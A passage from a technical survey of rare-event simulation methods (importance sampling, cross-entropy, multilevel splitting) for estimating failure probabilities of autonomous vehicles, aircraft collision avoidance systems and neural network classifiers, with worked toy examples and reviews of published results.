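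w(x) = exp(−x₁²/2) / exp(−(x₁ − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x₁)

On the frontier this is e⁻⁸, or 1/2,981, and it gets smaller further in. About half the draws fail. To find the variance, average the weight over region A under the operational distribution. Completing the square gives −x₁²/2 + 8 − 4x₁ = 16 − (x₁ + 4)²/2, so

E_p[ 1{x₁ ≥ 4} w(x) ] = e¹⁶ Φ(−8) ≈ 5.53 × 10⁻⁹

Dividing by P² = (3.17 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ gives 5.51. The squared relative error is (5.51 − 1)/N, and setting it equal to 0.1² gives

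N = 4.51 / 0.01 ≈ 451

Direct sampling needs (1/P − 1)/0.01 runs, or about 3.2 million, for the same relative error. The shifted proposal needs 7,000 times fewer runs, and the advantage grows as the failure becomes rarer.

| Failure if x₁ is at least | Failure probability | Runs for 10% relative error, direct sampling | Runs with the proposal centered on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 million | 451 |
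| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 349 million | 568 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 101 billion | 687 |

The exact center matters little in this direction. Moving it from 4 to 4.1 saves four runs.

### One component for each dominating point

The calculation worked because region A lies entirely behind a flat surface through its most likely failure. For a proposal centered at a failing point a, with the operational distribution standard normal, the weight is

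w(x) = exp( −|a|²/2 − a·(x − a) )

No weight exceeds exp(−|a|²/2) for inputs on or beyond the hyperplane that passes through a at right angles to the line from the origin, because a·(x − a) is zero or more there. Failures on the origin's side of the hyperplane can have enormous weights. If the system failed everywhere outside a circle of radius 4 around the origin, the failing input (−4, 0) would have a weight of e²⁴, about 26 billion, under the proposal centered at (4, 0).

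To keep the weights down, *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divides the failures among several such points, called dominating points. Its algorithm finds the most likely failure, cuts away everything beyond the flat surface through that point, finds the most likely failure in what remains, and repeats until no failure is left. The proposal is a mixture, so the tester picks one of the points at random and draws from a normal distribution centered there. The weight is p(x) divided by the density of the whole mixture.

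On the toy system, the algorithm stops after two rounds with the points (4, 0) and (0, 4.5). If the tester draws equally often from both components, estimating the total failure probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 810 runs. Region A holds about nine tenths of the failure probability, and allocating nine in ten draws to it reduces the number of runs to about 460.

The number of dominating points depends on the shape of the frontier and can far exceed the number of failure regions. If the failure region were the outside of a circle, the algorithm would never finish, because the flat edge of each cut touches the circle at only one point. A dominating point also need not be the most likely failure in its neighborhood, as *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out. Earlier cuts may have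 removed a more likely one beside it.

Bai and colleagues avoid the endless case by considering only models whose output is piecewise linear in the input, such as random forests and networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs through unchanged. They find each point by mixed integer programming, an optimization in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. For a network, these variables indicate which neurons are active. The method therefore requires the network's weights, and the problem grows with the number of neurons.

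In return, they prove that the mixture is efficient. With normal inputs, as the failure threshold rises and P falls exponentially, the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows at most polynomially in the threshold. The right-hand column of the table shows this kind of slow growth. The proof requires every dominating point. If one is missing, a rare draw that lands in the uncovered part can have a huge weight, and the guarantee may fail.

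Bai and colleagues tested the method on small models. Using a random forest with two inputs, they compared their shifted normal proposal with one that spread its draws evenly over a square. As they made failures rarer, the error rose about twofold with the shifted normal and about eightfold with the even spread, which is an easy baseline to beat. A more demanding test used models that separate gamma rays from cosmic rays in telescope data with ten features per image. They added random noise to a correctly classified example and estimated how often the classification changed. The algorithm found 53 dominating points for a random forest and 217 for a network with only two layers of 20 neurons. With 50,000 draws, the confidence intervals were narrow at every noise level. However, the intervals came from the same draws as the estimates, so they are weaker evidence than agreement with an independently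 known answer.

### Learning the frontier with a classifier

A real vehicle or aircraft controller has no formula that an optimizer could search for dominating points. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles*, proposed learning the set of failures from test results and building the proposal from what the model learned. Corso and colleagues describe a version of the method that goes as follows:

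- run the system on a set of inputs and label each one safe or failing;
- train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the two groups with a flat boundary after mapping the inputs into a space with more dimensions;
- find the points on the failing side at which the components of a normal mixture have their highest density;
- center the components on these points, draw new inputs from the mixture, run the system on them and weight the failures.

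The last step keeps the classifier's mistakes from biasing the estimate. The tester runs the real system on each draw to see whether it fails, so a badly placed boundary only makes the estimate noisier. If the tester saves effort and uses the classifier's label instead, the procedure estimates the probability of the region that the classifier labels as failing, which may differ from P.

Training the classifier requires examples of failures. One way to find them is to spread the first runs evenly over the input space. In the toy system, about 27% of the points on an even grid over the square from −6 to 6 fail, compared with one in 28,500 operational inputs. But Corso and colleagues note that this approach does not scale to many dimensions. For an encounter with 120 sensor errors, a grid with even two values per error would have 2¹²⁰ points, or about 10³⁶.

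Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, replaced the support vector machine with a neural network and searched that network for dominating points. The search uses only this network, so the system under test can be a black box of any size. They report reaching 10% relative error with 43 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and a gain of more than 600 times on a traffic-sign classifier. Both figures are far below the factor of 7,000 for region A, where the frontier is flat and its position known. Their basic setup draws the training inputs from the operational distribution. For a system as safe as the toy one, even 10,000 such inputs would usually contain no failure, so the first failures would have to be found another way.

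*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) estimates an upper bound on P instead of P itself. It uses the classifier to enclose the failures in a larger region and estimates the probability of that region. The method assumes that if an input fails, any input with larger values in every coordinate fails too. Any input below a known safe one in every coordinate is therefore also safe, and the tester can leave it out of the region. The bound is useful for showing that a system meets a limit, but Arief and colleagues object that it helps little in comparing two vehicles with similar failure rates, since the bounds may differ for reasons unrelated to the vehicles.

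### Proposals built from adversarial attacks

For image classifiers, the search for a center can start from an adversarial attack. The goal is usually to estimate the chance that random noise changes the classification of one given image. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* explains why this needs a special method. The average chance of an error over many images is large enough to estimate by direct sampling because a few fragile images dominate it, but the chance for a single robust image can be extremely small.

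Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use attacks to steer the proposal toward vulnerable inputs. They compare the method with the first-order reliability method and cross-entropy importance sampling, and report accurate estimates on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They acknowledge that the method depends on an effective attack and cannot handle images as large as those in ImageNet. Thales Group's *Statistical Reliability ML*, a software package for noisy inputs, takes a similar approach. It searches for the most likely failure, optionally using adversarial attacks, and uses that point for a first-order estimate or importance sampling.

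The toy system shows how well an attack has to work. Suppose the attack returns (4.3, −0.8), a failing input close to the best one. Centering the proposal there raises the number of runs needed to measure region A from 451 to about 950. Now suppose it returns (4, 3), at distance 5 from the origin instead of 4. The offset of 3 in the direction that doesn't matter multiplies the average squared contribution by e⁹, about 8,100, and the tester needs 4.5 million runs, more than direct sampling would take. In an image, an offset like this can be spread over thousands of pixels, with a change in each too small to notice. An attack that fools the network every time may therefore still produce a poor proposal, and it is worth using extra computation to move the point as close to the original image as possible.

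An attack may also miss a failure that exists. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) suggests a proposal distribution that is guaranteed to cover every failure. The algorithm first uses abstract interpretation, a way of reasoning about a program's behavior on whole sets of inputs at once, to calculate regions that provably contain every failure. It then samples only inside those regions and weights the results. Because no failure lies outside them, the estimate can be unbiased even though the proposal is zero across almost all of the input space. The paper reports no experiments, and the approach requires access to the network's weights.

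### Why weights degrade in high dimension

The weight of an input with many independent coordinates is a product of ratios, one per coordinate. A slight mismatch between p and q in each coordinate hardly matters when there are two coordinates, but it can ruin the estimate when there are a thousand.

Take a standard normal operational distribution and a proposal with the same center but a standard deviation of σ. The weights average 1. Their mean square in a single coordinate is

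E_q[w²] = σ² / √(2σ² − 1)

and for d coordinates this number enters d times as a factor. At σ = 1.1 it is 1.0154.

| Number of inputs | Mean square weight, σ = 1.1 | Mean square weight, σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 120 | 6.3 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 million | 1.9 trillion |

A proposal that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, because it rarely samples the outer inputs, and those it does sample get very large weights. If its standard deviation is below 1/√2, about 0.71, the mean square of the weights is infinite even when the input is one-dimensional.

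The collapse happens because of the geometry of high-dimensional space. With 1,000 inputs, nearly all operational draws lie about 31.6 units from the origin, give or take 0.7, while draws from the proposal with σ = 1.1 lie about 34.8 units out. The two shells hardly overlap, so a typical draw from the proposal has a weight of about 0.00006. The weights still average 1 only because a draw very occasionally falls near the operational shell and has a weight in the thousands or more.

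Changing the distribution of irrelevant inputs can undo the gain in region A. Suppose the toy system has 998 more inputs that don't affect failure. If the proposal moves the center to x₁ = 4 and leaves the other inputs distributed as they are in operation, their ratios are all 1 and 451 runs are still enough. If it also widens the distribution of each of the other inputs by 10%, the tester needs about 2.4 billion runs, roughly 750 times as many as with direct sampling.

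Errors of that size are easy to make. A standard deviation estimated from 50 draws is off by about 10%, and a mean estimated from 100 draws is off by about 0.1 standard deviations. With 1,000 input variables, that error in every mean gives a mean square weight of e¹⁰, or 22,000. This is a problem for methods that fit the proposal to samples, such as the cross-entropy method, and a reason to change the operational distribution only in the few directions that lead to failure.

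### Effective sample size

A tester who doesn't know the true P needs a warning when a few heavy weights dominate the result. The usual one is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

When estimating a failure probability, both sums in the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², should run over the failing draws only. A hundred failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one of them has weight 1 and the other 99 have weight 0.001, the effective sample size is 1.2, and the estimate depends almost entirely on a single run.

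The effective sample size also gives the estimated relative error, √(1/ESS − 1/N). In direct sampling, the effective sample size equals the number of failures, hence the rule that a relative error of ten percent takes about 100 failures. In the region A example, about 225 of the 451 draws fail, but their effective sample size is about 82 because their weights are unequal.

Safe draws play no part in the failure estimate, so including them when computing the effective sample size would be misleading. Some of them fall near the center of the operational distribution and have large weights, so the effective sample size over all 451 draws would usually be only a few. That low value would matter to someone estimating an average over all of operation.

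A low effective sample size is a reliable sign of a problem, such as a badly scaled proposal in high dimension, a center too far from the frontier, or a mixture that rarely draws from the component that matters most. A high value is much weaker evidence that the estimate is sound, because the tester computes it only from the draws that occurred, which may have missed a failure region or a heavy weight. Tracking the value during the campaign helps somewhat. With a sound proposal, it rises roughly in proportion to the number of draws. A sudden drop means that a new draw has a much larger weight than any before it, and that the relative error calculated up to that point was too small.

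## The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method starts from the operational distribution, runs the system on a batch of draws, refits the proposal to the most dangerous draws, and repeats until the proposal covers the failures. It does not need an optimizer, a classifier or an adversarial attack to supply the proposal's center. In *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn describe it as adaptive importance sampling that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how close two distributions are.

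### Fitting a proposal to the failures

The tester first chooses a family of distributions q(x; θ), where θ stands for whatever can be adjusted, such as the mean of a normal distribution. The goal is the member of the family closest to the ideal proposal q*, which is the operational distribution restricted to the failures. The divergence from q* is

D = E_{q*}[ log q*(x) − log q(x; θ) ]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and becomes large when q(x; θ) gives little density to inputs that q* often produces. The first term doesn't contain θ, so minimizing D means maximizing the average of log q(x; θ) under q*. The negative of that average is the cross-entropy, hence the name. Substituting the formula for q* gives

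maximize (1/P) ∫ 1{g(x) ≤ 0} p(x) log q(x; θ) dx

The unknown P now only multiplies the whole expression, so it has no effect on which θ is best, and the tester can look for the best proposal without knowing the failure probability. The tester estimates the integral from draws x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾ from the current proposal, with the usual importance weights:

maximize Σᵢ 1{g(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ 0} w(x⁽ⁱ⁾) log q(x⁽ⁱ⁾; θ)

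This is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit in which each failing run counts w times. For a normal distribution with a fixed variance, the solution is the weighted average of the failing inputs:

new mean = Σᵢ 1{g(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ 0} w(x⁽ⁱ⁾) x⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σᵢ 1{g(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ 0} w(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

Corso and colleagues note that similar formulas exist for every natural exponential family, including the normal, exponential, gamma, Poisson and binomial distributions. Refitting these families takes almost no compute compared with running the simulator.

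### Thresholds that approach the failure region

The fit needs at least one failure in the batch. If a tester draws 1,000 inputs for region A of the toy system, where x₁ ≥ 4, the batch contains no failure 97% of the time. Both sums in the formula are then zero, so it doesn't give a new proposal. In the other 3% of cases, the batch usually contains a single failure, and the proposal moves to that input even though its x₂ value is due to chance.

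The remedy is to start with a looser definition of failure and tighten it each round. The tester sets a threshold γ so that a fraction ρ of the runs have margins below it. The refit uses the runs with g(x) ≤ γ, called the elite samples, in place of the true failures. Once γ would drop below zero, the tester sets it to zero, and the elite samples are real failures. Corso and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.2 as the usual range for ρ.

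For region A alone, with the variance fixed at 1, ρ = 0.1 and batches large enough to ignore sampling noise, the method takes three rounds:

| Round | Mean of x₁ in the proposal | Draws that really fail | Elite samples | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% | x₁ ≥ 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.2% | x₁ ≥ 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 25% | x₁ ≥ 4 | 4.23 |

In round 3 the top tenth of the draws would begin at x₁ = 4.60, beyond the frontier, so the threshold stops at the frontier and the update uses all the failing draws. Their weighted mean, 4.23, becomes the new center and matches the mean of x₁ under the ideal proposal. Without the weights, the new center would be 4.59, because the proposal produces extreme inputs too often.

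With the center at 4.23, the tester needs about 450 runs to estimate the probability of region A with a relative error of 10%, almost the same number as with the center on the most likely failure. The three fitting rounds of 1,000 runs each bring the total to about 3,450. Direct sampling needs about 900 times as many.

A smaller ρ takes fewer rounds but needs a larger batch. At ρ = 0.01 the toy system needs only two rounds, but a batch of 1,000 leaves only 10 elite samples. With 120 inputs, sampling errors in the fitted means multiply the mean square weight by about 3.3 when there are 100 elite samples and by about 160,000 when there are 10.

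The thresholds also depend on the margin. If the margin recorded only pass or fail, every safe run would have the same score, and a batch without failures would give no information about where to move the proposal. If the margin shrinks as runs approach one failure region but stays large until just before another, the proposal will move toward the first.

### Why the estimate needs fresh samples

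After the last refit, the tester draws a new batch from the final proposal and computes the weighted estimate from that batch alone. Reusing the fitting runs can go wrong in at least two ways, although it reduces the number of new runs needed, which matters when each run takes a lot of time or computation.

One mistake is to weight old draws using the density of the new proposal. The draws in round 3 came from a distribution centered at 3.32. Dividing by the density of the new proposal, centered at 4.23, gives an average estimate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for region A, which is a third too low however many draws the round contains. The tester can avoid this by dividing by the density of the distribution that produced each draw.

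The other error occurs even when the weights are correct. Suppose a tester stops at the first round in which any run fails and computes the estimate from that round. In about 3% of campaigns, a failure turns up among the first 1,000 operational draws, and the estimate is 1/1,000, some 30 times too high. These campaigns contribute P to the long-run average estimate. The remaining 97% go on to later rounds and contribute almost P again, so the procedure overestimates the failure probability by a factor of nearly two on average. This happens because the same draws determine both when to stop and the estimate. Computing the estimate from a fresh batch removes the problem, because neither the proposal nor the stopping time depends on that batch.

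### Early uses on aircraft and cars

According to Corso and colleagues, Kim and Kochenderfer used the method in 2016 to estimate the collision risk of aircraft collision avoidance systems. They used distributions from the natural exponential family, which can be refitted with a formula at each step.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the method to a much larger problem. They simulated six vehicles on two kilometers of the I-80 highway in California. The system under test controlled one vehicle, and a learned model of human driving controlled the other five. They tested two driving policies, one that relied mainly on lidar and one in which a neural network also used rendered camera images to steer. The score was the shortest time to collision during a run, and a run counted as dangerous if that time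 fell to a chosen limit, such as 0.14 seconds.

An input consisted of each car's starting position, angle and speed, plus 404 weights of the network that drove the surrounding traffic. With ρ = 0.01 and 5,000 runs per round, each refit had only 50 elite samples to fit a distribution over more than 400 numbers. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore let the mean of each network weight move by at most 0.01 and held the covariance fixed. These limits kept the importance weights numerically stable but also kept the proposal close to ordinary traffic.

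For the lidar policy, they fitted the proposal over 100 rounds and kept the version from the round whose runs came closest to collision. This favors lucky rounds, but they then drew 100,000 fresh runs for the estimate, so the selection does not bias it. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors.

| Limit on time to collision | Direct sampling, 1.3 million runs | Direct sampling, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy proposal, 100,000 runs |
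|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 2.0 ± 0.9 |
| 0.15 s | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| 0.19 s | 133 ± 3 | 132 ± 12 | 108 ± 10 |
| 0.20 s | 186 ± 4 | 185 ± 14 | 164 ± 14 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report that their proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as direct sampling, with the largest gains for the rarest events. This table shows a smaller gain in precision. At 0.14 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate is as precise as one from about 250,000 direct runs, and at 0.20 seconds it is no more precise than direct sampling.

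The acceleration also excludes the runs used for fitting, which numbered 500,000 for the lidar policy. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for direct sampling, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 0.45 per 100,000, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. Fitting is worthwhile when the event is much rarer or when fitting takes few runs.

Fitting took fewer runs for the camera policy, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. It used 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, followed by 50,000 fresh runs for the estimate. At the strictest limit, 0.22 seconds, the estimate was 5.9 ± 1.8 dangerous runs per 100,000, against 11.3 ± 4.6 from 50,000 direct runs, so the method was still more precise after counting the fitting runs. But the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the direct one at all four limits tested. At 0.24 seconds it was 19 ± 3 against 43 ± 9. Chance could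 explain such a gap, particularly since each method used the same runs for all four limits. Failures that the proposal rarely reached could also explain it, and 50,000 direct runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The fitted proposal boxed in the tested car and raised the speed of the vehicles behind it by 20%. At the strictest limits on time to collision, many of the dangerous events were sideswipes, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues measured that time from the center of the car, which is closer to its sides than to its bumpers.

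### One peak and two failure regions

A normal distribution has one peak, and the toy system has two failure regions. The divergence penalizes a proposal that gives too little probability to any part of q*, so the exact minimizer accounts for region B. With unit variance, the minimizer is centered at the average failing input, (3.82, 0.46). Most of the operational probability of region B lies near (0, 4.5), where the proposal almost never draws and where an input would have a weight of about 200. With this proposal, measuring the total failure probability to within 10% would take about 76 billion runs, compared with 2.85 million for direct sampling.

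In practice the tester is unlikely to notice, because the method never reaches this center with batches of ordinary size. With 1,000 runs per round and ρ = 0.1, about 26 of the 100 elite samples in the first round come from region B's side. The center then moves mostly toward region A, where failures are more common, and only about four elite samples come from B's side in the second round. In the third round usually none do, and the next refit no longer depends on x₂. The proposal ends up at about (4.23, 0), and the final estimate omits region B, as the first-order method does, but has a small standard error. If B were as likely as A, omitting it would halve the estimate, and the standard error would be just as small.

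A mixture of several normal distributions can put one peak on each failure region. Refitting a mixture has no closed-form solution, because the logarithm applies to a sum, so testers use the expectation–maximization algorithm. It alternates between dividing each sample among the components, according to how likely each component is to have produced it, and refitting each component to its share of the samples.

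But a component can move to a region only if some elite samples come from there, and the tester doesn't know how many regions there are. Two variants from 2025 address these difficulties.

### Safe cross-entropy importance sampling

*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) builds on an earlier improvement that uses every run, not just the elite samples. That improvement replaces the hard cut at a threshold with the smooth factor Φ(−g(x)/σ), which is near 1 for clear failures, 1/2 on the frontier and near 0 for safe runs far from it. It shrinks σ each round, so the factor approaches the true failure indicator.

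They add a heavy-tailed component, whose density falls slowly with distance from the center, and a penalty that removes unneeded components during the refit. At the start, all the draws come from the heavy-tailed component so that the search reaches remote regions early, and its share of the draws falls to nearly zero by the end. The tester starts with 20 components, and the penalty determines how many remain.

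Gao and Karniadakis compared this with the earlier method, in which the tester fixes the number of components in advance. They ran each method 50 times on each problem, with 1,000 samples per round. The table shows the hardest setting of each of three problems in which the inputs are standard normal and a formula gives the margin.

| Problem | Components | Error of the average estimate | Spread between runs | Average number of rounds |
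|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four regions | chosen by the method | 1.5% | 9% | 3.3 |
| | 2 | 3.7% | 12% | 7.5 |
| | 4 | 58% | 100% | 11.7 |
| Three regions | chosen by the method | 8.4% | 15% | 2.2 |
| | 3 | 24% | 7% | 3.7 |
| | 6 | 31% | 32% | 5.0 |
| Two opposite regions | chosen by the method | 0.01% | 6% | 3.9 |
| | 2 | 23% | 32% | 6.4 |
| | 5 | 24% | 33% | 6.3 |

Matching the number of components to the number of regions did not ensure an accurate estimate. Four components did far worse than two on the four-region problem, and Gao and Karniadakis suggest that the weights may have become unbalanced. With three components on the three-region problem, the 50 runs agreed to within 7%, the smallest spread for that problem, but their average was 24% off because the samples missed the third region. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that their estimate is right.

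The last problem has a failure probability of 8 × 10⁻¹¹, for which direct sampling would need about four trillion runs to match the 6% spread. Its two failure regions have flat edges, which suits importance sampling. On a more realistic heat-conduction problem with ten inputs, the method estimated a failure probability of 4.72 × 10⁻⁷, against a reference value of 4.69 × 10⁻⁷.

The method stops when the weights in the current batch vary little enough, and it computes the estimate from that same batch. This saves a batch of runs but biases the estimate, because the method is more likely to stop on a batch that happens to contain no large weight. The bias was small in most of these tests, where the true answer was known. A tester who doesn't know the true answer can remove the bias by computing the estimate from 1,000 new samples instead.

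### Subset adaptive importance sampling

Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, deal with collapse by using several normal proposals. They choose elite samples within each proposal, then pool them to set a common threshold, so one proposal in a favorable region can't supply all the elite samples. The algorithm then assigns each sample to the proposal most likely to have produced it and refits each proposal's mean and covariance to its assigned samples. If a few heavy weights dominate a refit, the algorithm raises the weights to a power below 1 to make them more even. This distorts only the fit, because the estimate still uses the true weights.

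One test problem has four failure regions but only two most likely failure points, and a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. With two proposals and 200 samples per proposal in each round, the typical error was 34%, because the proposals converged on the two most likely points. The error fell to 4.5% with four proposals and 3.5% with six. A competing algorithm from *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) also used four proposals but found only two of the four regions.

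Helal and Elvira report accurate results for failure probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, but the savings over direct sampling vary widely across that range. On the four-region problem, ten rounds with six proposals take 12,000 runs, about a thousandth of what direct sampling needs for the same error. On a problem with a failure probability of 7%, 30 proposals took about 30,000 runs to reach an error of 3.5%, which direct sampling would have reached in about 10,000.

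They also reuse the runs from every round, averaging the estimates with weights that favor later rounds. The gain was slight, from 3.5% to 3.3% in the case with six proposals, because early proposals rarely produce a failure and so contribute little.

### Random simulators and many inputs

Both variants assume that a given input either always fails or never does. A simulator with internal randomness may fail on the same input one time in a hundred. Cao and Choe adapt the cross-entropy method to such simulators, for which the ideal proposal is different. If input x fails with probability s(x) and the tester runs each draw once, the variance is lowest when the proposal q(x) is proportional to p(x)√s(x). The ratio q(x)/p(x) for an input that fails 1% of the time should then be a tenth of the ratio for one that always fails. Alternatively, the tester can treat the simulator's random numbers as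 part of x, but this makes the input much longer.

High-dimensional inputs remain the method's main weakness. Chan and Kroese, in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, report that in some high-dimensional settings the weights can degenerate so badly that the estimate becomes unreliable, and they propose a variant intended to stay reliable as the dimension grows. Gao and Karniadakis acknowledge that their heavy-tailed component helps little in high dimensions.

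Helal and Elvira tested this on a failure region with a flat edge and a probability of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ for any number of inputs. With 80 inputs, their method gave 2.13 × 10⁻⁴, with a spread of 6.5% between runs. A method with a single proposal gave 5.6 × 10⁻¹², too low by a factor of about 40 million. But the successful runs used 15,000 samples per round for seven to nine rounds, only about eight times fewer than direct sampling would need. Multilevel splitting keeps the sequence of thresholds but fits no distribution, so it has no importance weights that could degenerate.

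## Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a rare failure probability as a product of several larger ones. The tester measures how often the margin falls below a loose threshold, then how often inputs below that threshold also fall below a tighter one, and so on until the threshold reaches zero. Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951, in work on particle transmission. Structural engineers know one version as subset simulation, which Au and Beck published in 2001.

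### A product of conditional probabilities

Take thresholds γ₁ > γ₂ > … > γ_K = 0, with γ₀ set to infinity. An input whose margin is below one threshold is also below every looser one, so

P = ∏ₖ P( g(x) ≤ γₖ | g(x) ≤ γₖ₋₁ )

If each factor is about 0.1, a batch of 1,000 inputs contains about 100 that pass the next threshold, which is enough to measure the factor by counting. To measure factor k, the tester needs inputs that follow the operational distribution restricted to g(x) ≤ γₖ₋₁. The inputs that passed the previous threshold follow that distribution, but there are only about 100 of them. Copying them restores the batch to 1,000 but adds no information, so the tester moves each copy by a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position.

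Each step has to leave the restricted distribution unchanged. For standard normal inputs, one such step is

x′ = (x + s·z) / √(1 + s²)

where z is a fresh standard normal vector and s sets the size of the step. The division keeps the variance at 1, so x′ is standard normal whenever x is. The tester runs the system on x′, and the copy moves there if g(x′) ≤ γ and otherwise stays where it is. For example, if the threshold requires x₁ ≥ 2.4, a copy at x₁ = 2.6 with s = 0.5 moves about 43% of the time. Larger steps explore faster, but the chain rejects more of them.

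Every step requires one run of the system, but according to Corso and colleagues, the method scales better to high dimensions than methods that fit an explicit distribution.

### The algorithm

The adaptive version sets its thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs from the operational distribution and run the system on each.
2. Sort them by margin and set γ to the margin that a fraction ρ of the batch does not exceed. If that margin is below zero, set γ to zero.
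3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of the batch with g(x) ≤ γ.
4. If the running estimate is below a limit P_min, stop and return zero. If γ is zero, stop and return the running estimate.
5. Discard the inputs above γ, refill the batch by copying survivors at random, move every copy T steps, and go back to step 2.

Webb and colleagues added the limit P_min. Without it, the algorithm would never stop on a system that cannot fail, because it would keep finding slightly lower thresholds above zero. The running estimate can only decrease, so if the algorithm returns zero, the final estimate would have been below P_min. P itself may still be above P_min, since the estimate may be wrong.

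The thresholds can also be fixed in advance. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which concerns communication networks, does this partly because it is simpler. The paper's method also avoids the chain over inputs. When a simulated run reaches a threshold, the tester saves the simulator's complete state and restarts several copies from it with new random numbers. Lee and colleagues could not have done this with the compiled ACAS X prototype they tested.

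### The toy system in five rounds

With ρ = 0.1, the toy system's failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ is the product of four factors of 0.1 and a last factor of 0.35. The figures in the table are for 1,000 samples per round and leave out sampling noise.

| Round | Margin threshold | Fraction that passes | Running estimate | Passing inputs on region B's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 26 of 100 |
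| 2 | 1.60 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 19 of 100 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 14 of 100 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 11 of 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.35 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 34 of 351 |

A single normal proposal fitted by the cross-entropy method loses region B by the third round. Splitting keeps region B because survivors near B produce copies near B, and no single peak has to cover both regions.

For the relative error, suppose that the samples in each round are independent. A factor p measured on N samples has a squared relative error of (1 − p)/(pN), and these add up across the rounds:

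(4 × 9 + 0.65/0.35) / 1,000 ≈ 0.038

The square root is about 20%. Real errors are larger, because copies of the same survivor stay similar unless the chains are long.

### Counting the runs

The first batch takes N runs, and each of the four rounds of moves takes N × T. The total for the toy system is 1,000 × (1 + 4T) runs. Direct sampling would need about 750,000 runs for the same 20% error.

| Chain steps per round | Runs for splitting | Compared with direct sampling |
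|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81,000 | 9 times fewer |
| 188 | 753,000 | about the same |
| 1,000 | 4 million | 5 times more |

Whether splitting saves any runs therefore depends on how many steps the copies need to stop resembling their originals. Splitting needs more runs than sampling from a well-matched proposal. Reaching 10% error with 20 steps would take about 300,000 runs, compared with about 3,450 for the cross-entropy method on region A alone.

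Subset simulation needs fewer runs. It extends each of the 100 survivors into a chain of ten states and keeps every state, so each round takes 900 new runs and the toy system takes 4,600 in all. The error is larger than 20%, however, because successive states of a chain are similar.

Another way to reduce computation is to run a faster, less accurate approximation of the simulator most of the time. *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (2026) starts from a coarse model's failure probability and adds corrections from a series of finer models. Only inputs on which two successive models disagree about failure contribute to a correction. The models must agree when the margin is far enough from zero, so the method moves its samples only within a band around the failure boundary. The method requires a bound on how much successive models can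 differ, which is easier to get for a numerical solution of equations than for a driving simulator.

### Formally checked properties and image classifiers

The 500 formally checked properties of the six-input collision-prediction network gave Webb and colleagues an unusually good test of the method. They used 10,000 samples, ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 chain steps, and drew inputs uniformly from the region each property covers. Their probabilities are therefore shares of that region, not failure rates in traffic.

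Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 properties that can be violated, including the 8 that ten billion direct draws missed. It returned zero for the other 328. The two methods agreed where direct sampling gave reliable values. No independent value was available for the 8 rarest, so the evidence there is that counterexamples exist and that 30 repeated runs gave similar estimates.

A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, against 3 minutes for direct sampling. That comparison favors splitting when violations are common, because direct sampling always used ten billion draws. For a violation probability of one in 1,000, splitting with the paper's settings takes about 20 million network evaluations and gives an idealized error of about 5%. Direct sampling reaches the same error with 370,000 evaluations. By the same arithmetic, splitting with these settings needs fewer evaluations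 than direct sampling only when the probability is below about 5 in a million.

They went on to estimate how often random changes to the pixels of an image alter a classifier's answer:

- On small networks for handwritten digits and color photographs, a splitting estimate took a few minutes, and a direct estimate with five billion draws took about twenty.
- On a network with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes with only 300 samples, and direct sampling took about an hour for five million draws.

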